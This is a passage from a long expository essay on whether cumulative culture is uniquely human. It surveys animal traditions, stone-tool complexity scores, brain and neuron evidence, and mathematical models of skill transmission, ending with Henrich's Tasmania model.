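Thomas Morgan, an evolutionary anthropologist who was not involved, told Scientific American that this was the best evidence yet that wild chimpanzee traditions have evolved cumulatively. Gunasekaram and colleagues claim only "a few instances" of cumulative culture. They suggest that it stayed at an early stage in chimpanzees because their groups have little contact with each other, and that human ancestors moved between groups more. Chimpanzee data can't test the suggestion about human ancestors, but if it is right, the human advantage comes partly from more contact between groups.

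### The leaf tools of New Caledonian crows

Crows on the Pacific islands of New Caledonia cut strips from the barbed edges of pandanus leaves and use them to pull small prey out of vegetation. Gavin Hunt and Russell Gray described three designs: wide, narrow and stepped. A crow makes the stepped tool with a series of cuts that leave it sturdy at one end and pointed at the other.

Each strip leaves its exact outline on the leaf, so researchers can study tools that a crow made years ago without seeing the bird. *Population Genetic Structure and Colonisation History of the Tool-Using New Caledonian Crow* calls this record unique, but the record goes back only several years, so Hunt and Gray had to infer from the present designs that all three had a common origin and that better tools had evolved from worse ones. Gruber and colleagues add that nobody had measured the advantage of the stepped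 design. Researchers had inferred from its more complex look that it worked better.

The evidence for social learning is better, though indirect. A December 2025 review, *The flexible, the stereotyped and the in‐between*, reports that captive adult crows that were proficient with sticks but had no experience of pandanus tools did not make them when given the leaves. Young crows that take up the tools have at least one parent that uses them, watch their parents closely, and need a year or more to reach adult skill. The review also cites non-cultural explanations for the local designs.

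*Mental template matching is a potential cultural transmission mechanism* proposes that a crow could learn to make a tool by remembering the shape of a finished one and reproducing it, without copying its parents' movements. This would explain how a design could persist. To show that the designs have improved, researchers would still have to compare how well they work and find out which came first.

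### Whale songs that grow and collapse

Humpback whale songs change quickly enough for researchers to record their evolution directly. Only mature males sing. They arrange sounds into phrases, repeat a phrase to make a theme, and sing several themes in a fixed order. Most males in a population sing the same song at any one time, but the song keeps changing as singers add, alter or drop parts.

In *When does cultural evolution become cumulative culture?*, Garland, Garrigue and Noad (2022) analysed 214 humpback whale songs by 46 singers, recorded off New Caledonia from 1998 to 2006. They scored each song's complexity by combining its length, number of themes and number of sound types. Within a line of related songs, complexity tended to rise from year to year. Every few years, a song from a neighbouring population replaced the local one entirely, and complexity fell.

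In 2003, for example, the average whale song had 8.8 themes and about 30 types of sound, and lasted just over ten minutes. The song that took over in 2004 had 4.4 themes and 11 types of sound, and lasted under four and a half minutes. An earlier study suggested that whales can learn a few new parts at a time but have to simplify when they learn a whole new song at once.

The changes are well documented, but it is unclear whether they are improvements. Garland and colleagues say that the song meets Mesoudi and Thornton's core criteria only on the assumption that females prefer novel songs, and no study has yet linked a male's song to the number of his offspring. *From Beethoven to Beyoncé* raises a more general difficulty. A blade can be objectively sharper than its predecessor, but listeners disagree so much about music that it is hard to say whether human music has improved since Beethoven,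 let alone whale song. Even if complexity counts as improvement, it does not keep accumulating, because every few years the whales lose most of what they had added.

### Sheep and moose that learn where to go

Bighorn sheep migration is probably the best field case. Hunters and diseases caught from domestic sheep wiped out many herds in the American West in the late 1800s, and wildlife managers later restocked the empty ranges with sheep from migratory herds. This was close to an experiment, because the newcomers had the genes of migrants but did not know the land.

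In spring, fresh growth appears first at low altitudes and then moves uphill, and a sheep that follows it eats better. Jesmer, Merkle and colleagues (2018, *Is ungulate migration culturally transmitted?*) put GPS collars on 129 sheep from four herds that had lived in the same place for more than 200 years, and on 80 sheep that managers had just moved. In the old herds, 65% to 100% of the sheep migrated. Only seven of the relocated sheep (9%) did, and managers had released all seven into herds re-established about 30 years earlier.

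To measure skill, the researchers compared the day a sheep was at a spot with the day the plants there were at their best. They compared the results with those of two simulated animals on the same land, one that wandered at random and one that knew exactly where and when the plants would peak. By this measure, sheep in the old herds knew roughly twice as much about local plant growth as the relocated sheep.

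The researchers then added four more sheep herds and five moose populations, which had occupied their ranges for about 10 to 110 years. They found that populations that had lived in their ranges longer were more skilled, and that migration increased with skill. National Geographic reports that it could take 50 or 60 years for half of a new sheep herd to become proficient, and longer for moose, perhaps because they are more solitary.

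Jesmer and colleagues put a generation at about seven years, so 50 or 60 years is seven to nine generations. An animal could learn its range by itself, but that knowledge would die with it unless others had learned it too. Genes are an unlikely explanation because the relocated sheep came from migratory herds. Differences in the land don't explain the results either, since the tendency to migrate was unrelated to how far the wave of plant growth travelled.

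But nobody observed the learning itself. GPS collars have not existed long enough to follow a herd for a century, so the rising curve comes from comparing populations of different ages. *On the interface between cultural transmission, phenotypic diversity, demography and the conservation* (2025) says that cultural migration is still a hypothesis that needs further testing, because corroborating evidence is lacking.

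This kind of improvement also has a built-in limit, because no herd could do better than the simulated animal with perfect knowledge.

### If accumulation is not the difference

Morgan, the anthropologist who praised the chimpanzee study, and Marcus Feldman of Stanford University start from cases like these in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* (2024). They compare human culture with animal culture and with two other ways parents influence their young. In epigenetic inheritance, parents pass on changes in gene activity that don't alter the DNA sequence. In parental effects, a parent's body or behaviour shapes its offspring in some other way.

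They conclude that neither accumulation nor faithful transmission is unique to human culture, so neither is likely to explain why humans came to dominate their environments. For example, the anthropologist Eli Elster reports in The Conversation's *How are Humans Different From Other Animals?* that groups of swamp sparrows appear to have passed down the same song syllables for centuries.

Morgan and Feldman then assess seven other possible differences. Four concern how inheritance works: whether individuals can pass on what they acquire in life, which routes traits take between individuals, whether new variants arise at random, and how wide a range of variants can be inherited. The other three are effects on the fitness of organisms, the fitness of genes and the course of evolution. Of the seven, they single out the range of variants. Morgan explains in Arizona State University's *What makes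 human culture unique?* (2024) that epigenetic and parental changes can also build up, but they eventually run into constraints and stop, which human culture has not done so far.

Morgan's proposed explanation is that humans can plan long sequences of actions with goals inside other goals. Making breakfast involves fetching the equipment, combining the ingredients, cooking them and serving the result, and each of these has steps of its own. If animals can't easily imagine such sequences, their cultures can't develop behaviours that depend on them. The Goualougo chimpanzees complicate this hypothesis. A chimpanzee that collects the right stick out of sight of the nest, digs a tunnel and then makes a brush seems to be pursuing at least one goal within another. The difference may only be that humans can handle many more levels of goals.

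Some of the comparisons are also loose. One of Morgan's examples is the leafcutter ant, whose young queens carry a mouthful of their mother's fungus to each new colony. Over millions of years, the fungus has become genetically different from its wild relatives. The fungus is passed on faithfully and changes accumulate, but these are genetic changes in the fungus that no ant had to learn from another.

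Many researchers would reject the claim that animal cultures accumulate. *Insights into human evolution from 60 years of research on chimpanzees*, a review of work at Gombe in Tanzania, says flatly that chimpanzees do not have cumulative culture. The review predates the genetic study, and it counts culture as cumulative only if it produces tools that no individual could devise alone. If the sceptics are right, accumulation may be uniquely human. But open-endedness would still distinguish human culture from animal culture, so the objection affects only the half of Morgan and Feldman's title that denies accumulation is uniquely human.

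*Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) had already treated human culture as an open-ended evolutionary system. Elster distinguishes two meanings of "open-ended". The first is breadth. Animal cultures mostly concern food and mating, while human cultures also cover clothes, table manners, religion and space stations. The second is the ability to get past a limit. Elster's example is a chimpanzee that keeps choosing better stones for cracking nuts until no hand-held stone would work any better. Tying the stone to a stick would get past that limit, and the same technique would improve throwing and cutting.

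Elster also concedes that researchers have not worked out how to measure open-endedness, what produces it or whether it has limits. Without a measure, it is hard to test whether animals lack open-endedness or just have much less of it than humans.

### Better techniques and new natural effects

In *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, Derex explains more precisely how a culture gets past a limit. Every technology uses natural effects, such as the way a hard edge cuts softer material. Derex distinguishes Type I cumulative culture, in which a group makes progress using effects it already exploits, from Type II, in which it starts to exploit new ones.

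Chimpanzees sometimes bite the ends of branches to make crude spears for hunting bushbabies. A group that would benefit from sharper spears could improve its biting technique over generations, which would be progress of the first type. But biting crushes and dampens the fibres, so at some point more skill would not make the spear sharper. Cutting the branch with a sharp stone would bring in a new effect and start another period of improvement. When that period ended, hardening the point in a fire would start one more.

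Derex's criterion of endless improvement is stricter than Morgan's description of a near-infinite set of behaviours. Derex notes that children can build infinitely many towers from a fixed supply of plasticine and sticks, but they soon reach a height they can't exceed. Adding grains of rice would let them build different towers, but not taller ones.

Making better use of a known effect may require very little understanding. Over several centuries, the sound holes in violins and their ancestors changed from circles to the modern f-shape, which doubled the power of the air resonance. The pace of change is consistent with makers copying imperfectly and keeping the instruments that sounded stronger. Derex sees little reason to expect only a few clever species to make this kind of progress. The improvements in pigeons, sheep and moss-sponging chimpanzees are all of this kind.

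New effects are often harder to adopt because they bring no immediate reward. A chimpanzee that accidentally cracks a nut gets to eat it and will probably try again, but an animal that bends a springy branch gets nothing. To make a bow, someone has to see that the branch could be useful, combine it with other things and put up with failures. Derex thinks this takes the ability to reason about causes and work towards distant goals. Others then have to learn a procedure whose purpose is not obvious, which takes sophisticated social learning. On this view, the individual-cognition and cultural explanations are both partly right.

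The boundary between the two types is not always clear. Derex counts adding repetition to a ritual as a new effect, because it exploits something about human minds, but counts changing the number of repetitions as a better use of an old one. Others might reasonably classify these differently. Animals also bring new effects into use. Derex accepts that a chimpanzee could learn to crack nuts with a stone and later discover that a hard surface underneath works better. If such lucky discoveries can build on one another, animals can take some steps of the second type too, and we need to explain why they take so few.

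The absence of an invention is weak evidence about a group's abilities. Derex cites Muthukrishna and Henrich's observation that Australia had no bows, spring traps or string instruments because nobody there had discovered how to store energy in elastic materials. Australians had the same kind of mind as people elsewhere.

### A difference of kind or of degree

This evidence contradicts some claims of human uniqueness. Other species can pass on traditions faithfully for a very long time. The claim that only humans improve what they learn from others is also hard to defend. The moss sponge is one documented improvement, and the sheep are good but not conclusive evidence of repeated improvement.

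Two narrower claims have better support. The first is that no wild animal is known to have built up a technique that none of its kind could invent alone. The chimpanzee tool sets are the most likely exception, but nobody has shown that a chimpanzee couldn't invent them alone. The second, and best supported, is that only humans keep bringing new kinds of things into their culture. No field case comes close to contradicting it: the whales' songs collapse, the sheep approach a ceiling, and the chimpanzees' few tool sets are all for getting food.

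The difference in abilities between humans and other animals seems to be one of degree. Chimpanzees can make tools in sequence, combine discoveries and learn from newcomers. Gruber and colleagues argue for continuity across species on similar grounds. In every species, a behaviour has to be learnable to persist as it is passed on, and they see this as a requirement for complex culture too.

Judged by results, the difference is more like one of kind than of degree. A culture that keeps finding ways past its limits will end up very far ahead of one that stops at a limit, even if both begin with similar abilities. Human culture may also have limits, since each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. So far, people have coped by dividing up the knowledge. Derex cites a study of Hollywood films in which the average crew grew from about eight people in the 1910s to about 604 in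 the 2000s.

A small difference in ability could therefore have produced a very large difference in technology, as the hominid variation argument requires. But the growth need not have begun when the ability appeared. Derex points out that discovering some natural effects helps people discover many others. People who kept fires going were more likely to notice that heat hardens wood, makes food easier to digest and makes some stones easier to flake. A culture could therefore change little for a long time and then advance quickly after one discovery, without any sudden change in the people.

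## When human capability grew, from stone tools, fossils and brains

If human technology sped up because brains improved, the brains should have improved first or at about the same time. A speedup while brains stayed the same must have had another cause, such as accumulated knowledge or a lucky discovery. Stone tools and fossil skulls give rough dates for both kinds of change, and some evidence on whether human capability ever jumped or only rose faster and faster.

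### Counting the steps in a stone tool

In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, Paige and Perreault (2024) looked for the date at which stone tools became too complex to make without cumulative culture. Toolmakers strike flakes off a lump of stone, called the core, and archaeologists can work out what the maker did from the scars and the waste. Their *A Dataset Describing the Manufacturing of Stone Tools Over 3 Million Years* (2023) lists 33 possible steps, such as turning the core, resting it on an anvil, or heating the stone so that it flakes better. Paige and Perreault read published descriptions of tools and recorded which steps were present, using a codebook to keep their judgements consistent. The score counts each technique once, so turning the core 20 times adds one point.

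They also needed a baseline for the complexity toolmakers can reach without building on earlier generations. Paige's doctoral dissertation, *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions* (2022), describes an early version. Chimpanzees take two steps to crack nuts with a hammer and an anvil. Goualougo chimpanzees take five steps to make a termite brush and a sixth to restore its worn tip. In an experiment by Moore and Perston, a person struck cores at randomly chosen points, aiming only to remove large flakes. Some of the results looked like hand-axes, and the longest sequence had five steps. The dataset also includes tools from an experiment with people who had never made stone tools, reported in *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission* (Snyder, Reeves and Tennie, 2022).

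ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) gives a baseline of one to six steps to make a tool. Hominins (humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees) made tools within that range until about 1.8 million years ago. Their tools then took four to seven steps until about 600,000 years ago, and five to 18 after that. Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago* reports 19 steps for a blade made in Finland about 10,000 years ago. By comparison, a 2.6-million-year-old flake from Ethiopia took three.

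*The evolution of hierarchically structured communication* describes two of the new technologies. In the Levallois method, the maker removes some flakes only to prepare for removing others, then frees a finished tool with a single last blow. Composite tools join a stone blade to a handle, often with an adhesive that needs careful heating. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* dates the earliest evidence of cumulative culture to a similar period, 750,000 to 125,000 years ago. It does so partly because people today find it difficult or impossible to learn to make many of these tools alone or just by watching.

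### How firm is the date?

Paige's dissertation used the same counting method and put the crossing at about 1.8 million years ago. By then, toolmakers at Nyabusosi in Uganda were using seven steps, one more than the termite brush takes. The 2024 study used a stricter test, which required tools to be significantly more complex than the baseline.

The baseline is open to dispute. If chimpanzees developed the termite brush over generations, as some researchers think, it should not be in the baseline, and removing it might make the date earlier. The novices in the experiments also had modern brains and had grown up surrounded by tools, so they may have invented things that an early hominin could not have.

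Counting steps also leaves out skill. Paige cites an experiment in which modern people struggled to make even simple flakes without someone to learn from. Stout and Hecht (2017), in *Evolutionary neuroscience of cumulative culture*, report that after 22 months and an average of 167 hours of training, learners understood toolmaking much better but had hardly improved at controlling their blows. A three-step tool can therefore be hard to make. However, *Costs of Early Stone Toolmaking cannot Establish the Presence of Know-how Copying* argues that early hominins could in principle have invented their tools individually. Researchers who disagree about whether early toolmaking had to be copied can accept the same step counts and still place the start of cumulative culture two million years apart.

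The acceleration is less certain than the scores suggest. Paige had only 12 toolmaking sequences from before about 770,000 years ago and 44 from after, and a larger sample is more likely to include something unusually complex. Paige fitted a model in which new steps accumulated slowly up to some date and quickly afterwards, and it placed the change between 740,000 and 40,000 years ago. When Paige allowed for errors in dating and counting, and reduced the recent sites to the same density as the old ones, the range covered nearly the whole 3.3 million years, though the best-supported dates were still in the last million. The model also assumed exactly one change of pace, so it would have dated such a change even if progress had sped up gradually.

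Whether the change was a discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense, an advance far above the earlier trend, depends on which trend we use, and the data are too thin to show which is right. In Paige's data, the highest score rose from two steps 3.3 million years ago to seven steps 1.8 million years ago. A straight line through those points would reach about 11 by 500,000 years ago, but the highest score by then was nine, at Boxgrove in England, so the first tools to break the old record came later than expected on that trend. If we instead take the long plateau before Boxgrove as the trend, there was almost no earlier progress, and any advance looks like an enormous jump.

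### What stone tools leave out

Most of what early hominins made has probably rotted, as chimpanzees' tools do. *Searching for the earliest archaeological record* notes that the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees probably used tools. Alex Mesoudi, who was not involved in the 2024 study, told Scientific American that ropes, nets or wooden structures might have been cumulative before 600,000 years ago without leaving a trace. The oldest wooden spears that Paige discusses survived in waterlogged ground in northern Europe, and he doubts that similar sites of that age exist in warmer regions. The lack of older spears from Africa is therefore only weak evidence that hominins there did not make them.

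Stibbard-Hawkes (2025), in *Reconsidering the link between past material culture and cognition*, looked at what present-day African hunter-gatherers own and found that these belongings would leave little evidence of symbolic behaviour, so an archaeologist who judged their owners' minds by the remains would seriously underestimate them.

The earliest known dates also tend to move back as people find older sites. Key (2026), in *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*, reports that the oldest known flaked stone tools were 2.6 million years old until 2015, when finds from Lomekwi in Kenya moved the date back to 3.3 million. A statistical estimate based on the spacing of known sites puts the true origin at about 3.9 million years ago, although Key warns that the estimate is more precise than the dates behind it.

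Toolmaking does not seem to have died out and started again. *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (Key, Williams and colleagues, 2025) found no gap in time between early African sites long enough to suggest that hominins had lost the knowledge. This is consistent with an unbroken tradition, but also with individuals repeatedly reinventing the technique.

Colagè and d’Errico (2025), in *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, cover much more than stone. They date the first well-established appearance of 103 cultural traits, including glue, beads, burial, fishing, medicine and sea crossings. Grouping the dates in their list into three periods gives:

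| Period | New traits | New traits per 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 million to 600,000 years ago | 18 | 0.7 |
| 600,000 to 100,000 years ago | 33 | 6.6 |
| The last 100,000 years | 52 | 52 |

The rate rises about tenfold and then about eightfold, so the change around 600,000 years ago was not the only one. Preservation must explain part of the rise, since beads and bone needles are more likely to survive for 50,000 years than for a million. Researchers also chose which traits to include, and might have divided recent art into more traits than ancient woodwork. However, Colagè and d'Errico cite a study that tested whether preservation could explain the rapid increase in symbolic objects after 45,000 years ago and concluded that the increase was real.

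### The same history on two clocks

We can learn little from stone tools about what humans have achieved since they began farming. The table below divides the time since the split from chimpanzees into stages, using round dates: 6 million years ago for the split, 12,000 for the first farming, 5,000 for writing and 250 for industry. It puts the start of complex stone tools at 600,000 years ago.

| Stage | Length in years | Share of the time since the split | Generations of 25 years |
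|---|---|---|---|
| Split to oldest known stone tools | 2,700,000 | 45% | 108,000 |
| Oldest stone tools to complex ones | 2,700,000 | 45% | 108,000 |
| Complex stone tools to farming | 588,000 | 9.8% | 23,520 |
| Farming to writing | 7,000 | 0.12% | 280 |
| Writing to industry | 4,750 | 0.08% | 190 |
| Industry to the present | 250 | 0.004% | 10 |

If a chart of all 6 million years were ten metres wide, the time since the first farmers would take up the last two centimetres, and the time since the start of industry less than half a millimetre. Almost any measure of human power, such as population or energy use, would look flat until the very end, then rise almost vertically.

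On a chart of the same width covering only the last 12,000 years, writing would appear a little past the middle, and the industrial period would take up about 21 centimetres. The chart would have room to show people domesticating one plant after another and metalworking spreading from region to region. Most farmers lived much as their parents had, and nobody at the time would have noticed a jump.

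Both charts are accurate, and which one is more useful depends on the process we want to explain. Twelve thousand years is about 480 generations, which is short for genetic evolution but long for culture, because people can learn something new and pass it on within a lifetime. The rise of human technology was therefore sudden by the standards of biology, although people made it in many small steps.

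However, the stages get shorter whichever clock the chart uses, and more happened in the last 250 years than in the 4,750 before them. Even a smooth curve that steepens this much would surprise anyone who expected the old pace to continue.

### What happened to brains

Stout and Hecht note that hominin brains tripled in volume during the period covered by stone tools. A chimpanzee's brain is about 400 cubic centimetres and a modern human's about 1,350. If the tripling had been spread evenly over 3.3 million years, brains would have grown by less than a thousandth of one per cent per generation. But Key reports that brains grew at different rates in different species, and that they grew within species as well as from one species to the next.

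Changes in the brain and changes in tools often happened at different times. Key puts the first modern-looking changes in the frontal lobe after 1.7 million years ago, in *Homo erectus*, roughly a million years before tools became more complex. *Homo sapiens* fossils from about 300,000 years ago already had brains of modern size. Simon Neubauer, Jean-Jacques Hublin and Philipp Gunz reported in 2018 that the braincase then gradually became rounder, and reached the modern range of shapes between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. The brain's size and outward shape were therefore modern more than 20,000 years before farming began, so changes in them can't explain the growth in human capability after that point.

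The brain might still have changed in ways that a skull does not show. But the change in climate at the end of the last ice age, combined with what people had learned about plants, is a more plausible cause of farming. People began farming independently in several parts of the world, including the Middle East, China and the Americas. The ancestors of Native Americans had separated from the other groups thousands of years earlier, so a new mutation shortly before farming could not have spread to all of them.

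Neanderthals are another useful comparison because their brains were about as large as ours. Paige found that their tools took nine to 13 steps to make, with a median of 10.5, while tools that *Homo sapiens* made before 12,000 years ago took seven to 15, with a median of 10. With only six Neanderthal sequences and 11 human ones, a moderate difference could easily go unnoticed. On Paige's other measure, the number of kinds of tool and core at a site, modern humans had a median of eight, against 6.5 for Neanderthals and a related species. If Neanderthals had much the same abilities as modern humans, those abilities probably go back to the common ancestor of both species, long before farming.

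### Counting neurons

Volume is a crude measure of a brain because some animals pack neurons much more densely than others. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues developed a way to count neurons. They dissolve brain tissue into a uniform liquid that leaves the cell nuclei intact, count the nuclei in small samples, and scale up.

Researchers found about 86 billion neurons in the human brain, including 16 billion in the cerebral cortex, the outer layer, which handles much of our planning and reasoning. Chimpanzees have an estimated 28 billion, including six or seven billion in the cortex. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a human, but nearly 98% of them are in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement. Its cortex has only about 5.6 billion.

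Herculano-Houzel also found that the human brain follows the same scaling rule as other primate brains. In rodents, larger brains have larger neurons, so a brain with ten times as many neurons is about 35 times as heavy. In primates it is only about 11 times as heavy. The primate rule predicts about 93 billion neurons for a brain of 1.5 kilograms, close to the actual human number. By this measure, the human brain is an enlarged primate brain, with no sign of a new kind of hardware. The rule describes only the number of neurons, though, and two brains with equal numbers could be wired very differently.

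The number of cortical neurons can't be the whole explanation either. In 2014 Mortensen and colleagues, who used a different counting method, estimated that long-finned pilot whales have about 37 billion neurons in the neocortex, more than twice the human figure. Yet pilot whales have no technology, so a large number of neurons is not enough to produce it. Their lack of technology doesn't show that they are unintelligent, because they have no hands and live in water, where they couldn't light a fire.

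### Better reasoners or better learners?

Cantlon and Piantadosi, in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (2024), give the individual-cognition explanation a biological basis. They argue that humans differ from other primates mainly in how much information the brain can store and pass between its systems per unit of time. In their view, genes raised this capacity by lengthening the period before birth in which the cortex forms neurons. The theory predicts that other species will partly succeed at tasks thought to be uniquely human, that humans will do better even on simple tests of memory and learning, and that a modest increase in capacity can make new kinds of thought possible.

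Much of the evidence fits this account. Cantlon and Piantadosi report that humans outperform other primates on basic memory, self-control and speed of learning, which we would not expect if what set humans apart were a special talent for social learning or language. They also argue that crows and ravens often match apes because the birds' small brains are densely packed with neurons. They interpret the animals' failures on the three-stage puzzle box as a sign that the amount of information in a task limits what an animal can learn from others.

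The theory less easily explains why toddlers only tied with chimpanzees on Herrmann's physical tasks, although a defender could reply that a toddler's capacity is still growing. The late timing of farming and industry is also a problem for the theory. If brains had reached their present capacity by 35,000 years ago at the latest, capacity could have made those advances possible but can't explain when they happened.

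The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and others argue that human brains grew partly because of culture. As Paige summarises it, useful skills began to accumulate over generations, and individuals who were better at learning and remembering them left more descendants. This favoured larger brains, longer childhoods, cooperation, teaching and language, which allowed more skills to accumulate. Paige notes that Ache hunters in Paraguay need decades of practice and observation to master their craft, so a long life is valuable to a species that depends on learned skills.

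Henrich's account explains the last 12,000 years better than its rival, since knowledge can keep growing while brains stay the same. Some of the longest toolmaking sequences come from societies that could support specialists. In Hawaii, a privileged class of craftsmen made stone adzes that few modern toolmakers could reproduce. But growing brains don't favour either account, because both predict them. Key describes several such "chicken and egg" problems. For example, a bone in the hand that helps to steady heavy tools might have made hand-axes possible, or generations of using hand-axes might have favoured the bone's evolution.

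Complex tools can't settle what made humans more capable. A small improvement in the learner makes a complex tool much easier to get right, whatever caused the improvement. Suppose a tool takes 18 steps and a learner has an 80% chance of getting each one right. The chance of getting all 18 right is 0.8^18, or about 2%. If the chance for each step rises to 95%, the chance of success rises to about 40%. For a three-step tool, the same improvement raises it only from 51% to 86%. The improvement could come equally well from a better memory, a better understanding of stone, or a better teacher.

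Stout and Hecht think the two explanations are partly a false choice. Watching an expert can show a learner what to aim for, but not how hard to strike or at exactly what angle. The learner has to find that out by practising, then watch or ask again with a better idea of what to look for. Toolmaking therefore needs both individual ability and social learning, used in turn. They also argue that cumulative culture is made up of several abilities that could have developed at different times, and that feedback between brains and culture may have been interrupted after it began. The biologist Kevin Laland and the psychologist Amanda Seed likewise concluded in a 2021 review that no single ability explains what makes human thinking distinctive, and that several reinforce each other.

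A combination of causes fits the dates best. Over the last two million years, brains and tools changed closely enough in time that either could have driven the other. Since farming began, technology has changed enormously, with no known comparable change in brains. A modest biological difference from other apes may have been necessary for all of this technology, but it cannot have been sufficient, because farming, writing and industry came so much later.

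## Mathematical models of how knowledge accumulates

A modest difference in how well individuals learn can, in principle, produce an enormous difference in what their descendants know. Since researchers can't rerun human evolution to check this, they model a simplified population, change one ability slightly, and calculate the effect over many generations.

### How long a skill lasts

Suppose someone invents a way of making rope and teaches it to one pupil, who later teaches one pupil, and so on. Each pupil learns the skill with probability *p*, and the first failure ends the chain. The skill lasts for 1/(1 − *p*) generations on average, counting the inventor's. That is 10 generations if *p* is 0.90, 20 if it is 0.95, and 100 if it is 0.99.

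Longer chains give people more chances to improve the rope. If one generation in 50 finds an improvement, a skill that lasts 100 generations gets two improvements on average, while one that lasts ten usually disappears before anybody improves it. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo uses the doubling between 0.90 and 0.95 to suggest that culture quite abruptly becomes much more useful as copying improves.

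The curve is smooth, though. It looks sudden partly because a rise in the success rate from 90% to 95% seems small, even though it halves the failure rate. Each halving of the failure rate doubles the length of the chain, whatever the starting rate.

If people teach more than one pupil, there is a true threshold at which a small improvement in learning makes it possible for a skill to last. Suppose everyone who can make rope teaches two others, each of whom learns with probability *p*, so that each rope-maker produces 2*p* new ones on average. If *p* is 0.45, each produces 0.9 others on average, and the skill is certain to die out, after reaching an average of ten people. If *p* is 0.55, each produces 1.1 others on average, and the skill has about a one in three chance of spreading for as long as there are people left to teach.

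### Gains against losses

In *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, Lewis and Laland (2012) simulated a whole culture instead of a single skill. They represented it as a list of traits, such as tools or techniques. Each group started with two of ten possible basic traits. At each step, it invented another basic trait, combined two traits it already had, modified one, or lost one. Groups tended to lose their less useful traits first. Lewis and Laland tried loss rates from 20% to 70% of steps and divided the remaining steps among the three kinds of innovation in many ways. For each setting, they simulated ten groups for 5,000 steps each.

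When losses made up more than half of the steps, some groups spent periods with no culture. At exactly half, a little culture accumulated. As the loss rate fell from 50% to 40%, the number, complexity and usefulness of traits all jumped. Lewis and Laland combined these measures into a single score. The loss rate alone accounted for 75% of the variation in this score, and the rate of combination alone accounted for 30%. The rate of inventing basic traits had no significant effect.

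The position of the jump follows from simple arithmetic. Each step adds at most one trait or removes one, so if a group loses a trait on 60% of steps, its number of traits must fall on average until almost none are left. A group that loses a trait on 40% of steps can gain a net average of up to 0.2 traits per step, or 1,000 over the whole run.

Cutting the loss rate in this design raised the rate of innovation, because the four rates had to add up to 100%. Lewis and Laland therefore ran a second set of simulations in which the rates varied independently. Loss still mattered most, but modification now mattered more than combination, which weakens their conclusion that combination is the main creative force behind cumulative culture.

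A low loss rate did not guarantee rapid growth either. Lewis and Laland compared two settings with a loss rate of 40%, assuming that groups with more traits go through more steps in a given time. The number of traits levelled off below about 80 when invention was the most common kind of innovation, but grew exponentially into the hundreds when combination and modification were more common. This is probably because a group soon has invented all ten basic traits, and then only combination and modification can add more. These made up 30% of steps in the first setting, less than the 40% loss rate, and 50% in the second.

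No simulated individual copies anything, so Lewis and Laland use the loss rate as a stand-in for transmission fidelity. They rely on earlier work by Enquist and colleagues, who found that the lifetime of a trait rises exponentially with fidelity. The simulations show that a small change in the loss rate can matter a great deal, but not how much better at copying a real species would have to become to cause that change.

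Fidelity depends on culture as well as genes. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* lists early improvements that were at least partly genetic, such as the ability to attend to something together and sophisticated language. It also lists later cultural ones, including simpler steps, general principles that help a learner fill in gaps, and formal teaching. A group could therefore cross a threshold in fidelity without a change in its brains.

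### Skill and the number of learners

In Joseph Henrich's model, skill can rise or fall depending on how many people learn from one another. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, Henrich (2004) imagines *N* learners who all try to copy the most skilled person in the previous generation. Henrich (2006) explained that he meant "skill" to include knowledge.

Most learners do worse than the person they copy. The most common result falls short by an amount *a*, which is larger for skills that are harder to learn. Results vary between learners, and *b* measures the spread. Henrich assumes that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. That tail raises the average result above the most common one by 0.577*b*, so the average result falls short by *a* − 0.577*b*.

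But learners are copying the best person, not an average one. In a group of *N* people whose skills follow the same kind of curve, the best is ahead of the average by *b* ln *N*, where ln is the natural logarithm. Average skill therefore rises by the best person's lead and falls by the average copying loss:

change in average skill per generation = −*a* + *b*(0.577 + ln *N*)

In a group of 400 with *b* set to 1, the best person is 5.99 units ahead of the average. If *a* is 7, the average learner loses 6.42 units in copying, so the group's average skill falls by 0.43 per generation. If the skill is one-seventh easier to copy, so that *a* is 6, the loss is 5.42 units and average skill rises by 0.57 per generation.

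Setting the change to zero gives the critical number of learners, e^(*a*/*b* − 0.577):

| Difficulty of the skill (*a*/*b*) | Learners needed to maintain it |
|---|---|
| 5 | 83 |
| 6 | 227 |
| 7 | 616 |
| 8 | 1,674 |
| 9 | 4,550 |

Each extra unit of difficulty multiplies the required number of learners by about 2.7. A group that shrinks from 4,000 to 1,000 learners can therefore start losing its hardest skills while still improving the easier ones.

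Accumulation needs some spread in results as well as accurate copying, because a few mistakes turn out to be improvements, which the next generation can copy. If every learner made the same mistake, nobody would ever outdo the person they copied, and skill would only fall. Perfect copying, with *a* and *b* both at zero, would preserve a skill forever but never improve it.

Crossing the threshold changes where a skill ends up, but the effect can be slow. In the group of 400, lowering *a* from 6.6 to 6.5 turns a loss of 0.03 units per generation into a gain of 0.07. Over a thousand generations, the skill would rise by about 68 units instead of falling by 32, but the change would be too gradual for anyone living through it to notice.

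### The dispute over Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain why Aboriginal Tasmanians had so few tools when Europeans met them in the eighteenth century. Their ancestors had walked from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Henrich counts about 24 items in their toolkit. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and sewn bark canoes.

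Excavations suggest that the Tasmanians lost some of their tools. Bone tools appear at Tasmanian sites at least 18,000 years old. At Rocky Cape, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, but only one for every 15 by 4,000 years ago. Bone tools then vanished about 3,500 years ago. Meanwhile, stone tools became somewhat finer.

Henrich assumes that Tasmanians had the same mental abilities as other people. He estimates that a population of about 4,000 would contain 800 to 1,000 people learning any one skill, because men and women did different work and he excludes children. In the model, that could be too few people to maintain the hardest skills but enough to keep improving the easier ones, which would fit the contrast between bone and stone tools.

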